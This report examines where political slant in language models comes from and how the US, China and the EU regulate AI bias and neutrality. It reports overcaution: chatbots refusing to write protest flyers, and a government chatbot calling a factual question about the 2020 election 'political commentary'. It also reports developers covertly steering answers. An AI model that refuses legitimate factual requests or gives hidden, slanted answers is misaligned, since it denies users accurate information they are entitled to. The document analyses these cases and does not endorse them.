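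The refusals do not mean that the models approve of these governments. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive one. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger. A test that used only one kind of request would have missed part of this pattern, because the models' opinions leaned towards democracy while their responses to requests for flyers suggested deference to autocrats.

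### Where does the slant come from?

The text a model learns from is one source of political slant. Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. When asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on how one defines democracy.

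Comparing languages within one model is useful because the company and most of the training stay the same while the available text differs. The control is imperfect, since later training may also be more thorough in English. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. State media wrote for human readers, and developers collected that text along with their other training data.

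Post-training is probably a larger source of the left-wing lean on policy questions. Barmettler cites Faulborn and colleagues (2025), who found that models start near the centre after pre-training and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. Santurkar and colleagues likewise found that training on human feedback shifted models' opinions towards those of liberal and better-off Americans.

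Lerner and Yvon found that models predicted some parties' manifestos better than others, to much the same degree before and after post-training. This seems to suggest that political slant comes from pre-training, but a model can predict a party's prose well without supporting its policies in its answers. Pre-training could determine which parties' texts a model predicts well, and post-training could determine which positions its answers support.

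It is less clear what in post-training causes the shift. Rozado suspected the people who rated ChatGPT's replies, or the instructions they received. Raters with left-wing views would be enough to cause it but may not be necessary, since Fulay and colleagues found a left-wing lean in reward models they had trained only to prefer true statements.

Companies seem to share the causes, whatever they are. On the Swiss questionnaire, the leading models agreed with one another more (92.3%) than politicians of the same party did (88.6%), and Barmettler found no detectable difference between models from different countries. Similar web text and similar ideas of a good answer could produce this agreement, as could training on one another's output, which The Decoder suggests for Grok. Swiss questions would probably not reveal every national difference, though, because a Chinese model can favour a Swiss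 minimum wage for the same reasons as an American one and still answer differently about Tibet.

Developers can also change a model's political lean on purpose. Rozado further trained an earlier OpenAI model on 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer ones, along with reworded versions of the questions. The computing cost less than $300, and the resulting model, RightWingGPT, consistently scored as right-leaning on quizzes that had not been part of its training. Intending a particular lean does not guarantee it, however. Gab advertises Arya as built on conservative principles, but half of Arya's answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments.

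Grok may have been selectively adjusted. In the Post's test, it took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's public views. The Decoder infers that somebody at the company intervened on that topic. The match supports that inference but doesn't prove it. Brookings also found that seven chatbots had changed little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one noticeable exception.

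A model's political position before post-training is an average of whatever text its developers happened to collect, and whether that position counts as central depends on the questionnaire used. It is therefore not a neutral baseline, even if it scores near the centre and post-training then moves the model left. The Chinese-language answer about democracy, for example, may be slanted because of the text collected for training, in which case removing all the later training wouldn't make it more neutral.

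## Which standards of political neutrality have governments adopted?

A government that bans bias in AI has to define "bias" clearly enough for a contractor or a judge to apply the definition. The United States has been writing such definitions since July 2025, first for the language models that federal agencies buy and then, in a draft, for those that companies sell to other customers.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

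On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). Its opening section says that ideological biases in AI models "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output", and calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies.

The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. White House budget director Russell Vought restated both that December in guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

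The principle of truth-seeking adopts the standard of accuracy by requiring models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It usefully adds that they must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Suppose studies estimate that raising the minimum wage would eliminate between zero and 100,000 jobs. A chatbot that gave the figure as 50,000 without acknowledging the uncertainty would depart from the principle, even if 50,000 later turned out to be right. The principle helps less with whether the government should raise the minimum wage, because facts and analysis settle only part of that question.

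The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and they may not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's own text, quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), adds "such as DEI", which Vought's version leaves out. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

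The word "intentionally" makes this mainly a standard of aim, in Patten's sense, rather than of effect. A developer can produce a left-wing lean by accident, as Fulay and colleagues did with their reward models, so a test that measures slant can't by itself show that anyone broke the rule. "Manipulate" might cover slightly more, but it also usually implies intent.

The exception for judgments that users ask for, or can easily see, is sensible. It allows a chatbot to write a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage when a user asks for one. But it also seems to allow a developer to build in a political view as long as users are told about it, and disclosing a view does not make the chatbot neutral.

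Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), point out that the order lists specific ideas as objectionable, including critical race theory, "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A defender could answer that lawmakers often write a general rule after seeing one kind of abuse, and the order's wording would also cover a developer who secretly encoded conservative judgments. But whether employers discriminate without meaning to is partly a factual question. A model that accurately reported the research would satisfy the first principle, but its vendor might still worry that it violated the second.

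The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicts that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Whether it does will depend largely on how cautious vendors become and whether they sell the public the same models they adjust for the government.

### What vendors have to show

Vought's guidance requires every new federal contract for a language model to include the principles as terms, and says agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. A vendor must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, materials for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency may also ask about content filters, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a government other than the federal one. A vendor that refuses to correct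 a violation can lose the contract.

The guidance suggests using the results of bias tests as evidence, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". This is the standard of mirrored requests, which Anthropic uses for Claude. It fits the principle imperfectly, because the test measures how a model treats two sides, while the principle concerns what the developer intended. A model could fail because of training text that nobody chose for its politics, or pass even though its developer tried unsuccessfully to slant it.

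The guidance sets no passing score either. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first complaint is serious because a vendor that picks its own topics, pairs and grader has considerable influence over the result.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. According to Harper, the memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and provides templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing contracts. Each part of the department may adapt the language to the context and risk of a purchase. The memo also suggests that contracts define their key terms, so a definition of "ideological dogmas" might first appear in a contract, and the Army's definition could differ from the Navy's. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

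### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the administration launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal information and services. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how the chatbot responded when users asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. On the first day, it answered that official federal assessments had not found fraud on a scale that changed the outcome, contradicting Trump's false claim that he won. On the second day, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

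The first answer was accurate, and the second made no false statement about the election. Neither expressed a political opinion, so both would meet a standard that prohibits expressing one. But the findings of federal assessments are on record, and by calling the question a request for commentary, the chatbot treated a disputed fact as a difference in values.

On the second day, the chatbot still rejected the president's statement that inflation under Joe Biden was the "worst" ever, and cited official price data. So a general rule against contradicting the president can't explain the change, though a narrower rule about elections could.

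AFP could not establish whether the administration had altered the settings. If officials withdrew the answer to spare the president embarrassment, they violated neutrality of aim. If they wanted to keep a public service out of arguments about elections, they may not have violated it, though they still gave up some accuracy. A user sees the same refusal in both cases. The truth-seeking principle doesn't clearly forbid this refusal, because it requires truthful responses to factual questions but doesn't specify when a model may decline to answer.

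### What consumers expect

The 2025 order advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" (quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a standard for that marketplace in a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026). A second executive order, from December 2025, had directed the FTC to do so.

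The draft applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to the consumer's decisions. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as accurate but secretly instructs it to omit any study that found job losses after a minimum-wage rise. The advertisement and the failure to disclose the instruction could mislead users, and some would not have paid for the chatbot had they known.

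The standard is therefore what a reasonable consumer expects. The FTC argues that companies have created an expectation of accuracy through their own marketing. Its draft cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The draft also claims that truth and accuracy are often "implicit objectives in requests to AI systems", as quoted by the technology think tank TechFreedom (2026). It cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers. If that is roughly right, users have little chance of noticing hidden steering.

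The draft targets deliberate choices. Its example is a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts without telling users. The draft doesn't target ordinary mistakes that come from a model's technical limits. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), it also isn't aimed at companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

A company can avoid the charge by disclosing what it does, but a notice deep in the terms of service won't be enough. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice must be. According to the FTC's summary, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), companies must make clear that they are "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

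On this theory, a slanted chatbot can be legal. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that a company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes, provided it doesn't state or imply otherwise. Gab advertises Arya as conservative, so conservative answers would presumably deceive nobody. Arya also gave the Washington Post many left-leaning answers, which fit that advertising less well, though the FTC might attribute them to technical limits.

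Expectations also change. In the study Harrison described, Americans of both parties saw a left-wing slant in chatbots. If everyone came to expect that slant, a chatbot might stop being deceptive without changing its answers. Relying on expectations is reasonable in a law about deception, but it makes for a poor definition of political bias, because an answer doesn't become fairer when people get used to it.

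### Correcting bias or introducing it

The FTC's draft names one state law as a possible cause of deception, Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court told the state's attorney general not to enforce the act for now. Colorado replaced the act in May.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and similar matters. According to the official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), businesses must tell people that they use such software, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and let people correct false data and ask for human review. The law also sets out how developers and their customers share fault in lawsuits over discrimination that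 existing law prohibits.

When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to serve the state's ideological aims. The worry is that a developer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results will quietly adjust accurate predictions. The NCLC, a consumer-law group, rejects this argument in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accusing the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

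Both can be right about some programs. Suppose a hiring program predicts that 30% of applicants from an ethnic minority would do a job well, and 50% of other applicants. The developer removes the gap by raising the minority applicants' scores until the program predicts that 50% of them would do well too. The effect on accuracy depends on how many of them actually would.

| Minority applicants who would do well | Statistical bias before the change | Statistical bias after the change |
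|---|---|---|
| 50% (the program learned from prejudiced verdicts) | −20 points | 0 points |
| 30% (others had denied them training) | 0 points | +20 points |

In the first case, the change corrects a bias by both standards, and the FTC should have no complaint about accuracy. In the second, the change corrects a bias by the standard of equal scores but introduces one by the standard of accurate prediction. The developer may not know which case applies, because there are no performance records for rejected applicants. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Michael Lawler asked the FTC how it would ensure that companies could still work to prevent discrimination.

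The FTC also argues that federal law overrides Colorado's where the two conflict. According to PPC Land, this argument requires a court to find that a company can't obey both. But if disclosing an adjustment keeps it from being deceptive, a company could obey both by adjusting its scores and disclosing that it had. The argument therefore looks weak, unless Colorado somehow prevented the disclosure. No court has yet ruled on it.

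Colorado's law has little to do with chatbots' political opinions. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) excludes systems that only answer questions, as long as nobody intends them for decisions of this kind and their terms of use forbid that use. The rejected campaigner might benefit from its rules on notice and review, but someone who got a one-sided answer about the minimum wage would not.

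### Can the FTC judge neutrality?

The FTC received more than 300 comments on its draft. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* reports that most were critical, including some from conservative or libertarian groups. America First Legal, a conservative organisation, wants the FTC to adopt the policy in full, arguing that a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect a product advertised as useful and reliable to take overwhelmingly liberal positions. The R Street think tank replies that most chatbots already carry disclosure statements, so the FTC would struggle to prove deception. But a general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes wouldn't disclose that its developer had steered it on purpose.

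Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that there is no "unaltered" model for developers to return to, because post-training always involves choices about which answers are better. They accept that a single factual claim can be accurate or inaccurate, but argue that accuracy makes no sense as a measure of a language model's overall behaviour, just as it makes no sense for a search engine's ranking.

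This is a good argument against treating a raw model as neutral, but the FTC doesn't always need a neutral model for comparison. In the example with the hidden instruction about job losses, the FTC could compare what the company promised with what the company told the chatbot to do. If a company has promised nothing specific, however, the FTC has to decide what an unsteered answer would have contained, and the draft doesn't explain how. In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects the industry to complain that "objectivity", "ideological objectives" and "best output" have no clear definitions.

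The three groups' other main objection is constitutional. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers that they claim to report the truth, so any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. Most Americans would call that censorship. The groups argue that developers' choices about what a model writes are also protected speech, and they quote the Supreme Court's view that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression.

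The FTC can answer that freedom of speech has never protected false advertising, and the three groups agree that it may police marketing claims. They and the FTC disagree mostly about implied promises. If merely selling a chatbot implies a promise of neutrality, officials must examine the politics of its answers to judge whether the company kept that promise. A later administration could then use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines, as the groups warn.

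Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* exaggerates the danger when it warns that the FTC could punish a company whose model included information about slavery. The draft's example concerns a developer who replaces a correct answer with a false one, which an accurate account of slavery does not do. The draft's omissions are better evidence of one-sidedness. CyberScoop notes that the draft cites Anthropic more than half a dozen times but leaves out Elon Musk, who has publicly admitted intervening when Grok's answers upset him. Grok is advertised as "truth-seeking", so these interventions are an obvious case to consider under the standard of consumer expectation.

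The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have finalized the statement. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, because it would only describe how the FTC intends to apply a law it can already enforce.

### China and the European Union

China's standard for chatbots is openly political. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also require providers to improve accuracy and prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex. A chatbot that gave equal space to the cases for and against one-party rule might do well on a test of mirrored requests and still break these rules. The American order also singles out disfavored ideas,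 but it governs what federal agencies buy, while the Chinese measures cover services offered to the public.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not generally require ideological neutrality. Its standard for bias comes largely from existing law. Developers of systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that sort job applicants, will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Systems intended to influence how people vote are also high-risk, but an ordinary chatbot isn't built for that purpose, even if its answers change some votes.

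Even in hiring, EU law only partly protects political views. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on political opinion, but it mainly binds public authorities. The EU directive on equal treatment at work covers "religion or belief" but does not mention politics. If a private firm's software rejected an accountant for political campaigning, the accountant might therefore have to rely on national law, which varies between member states.
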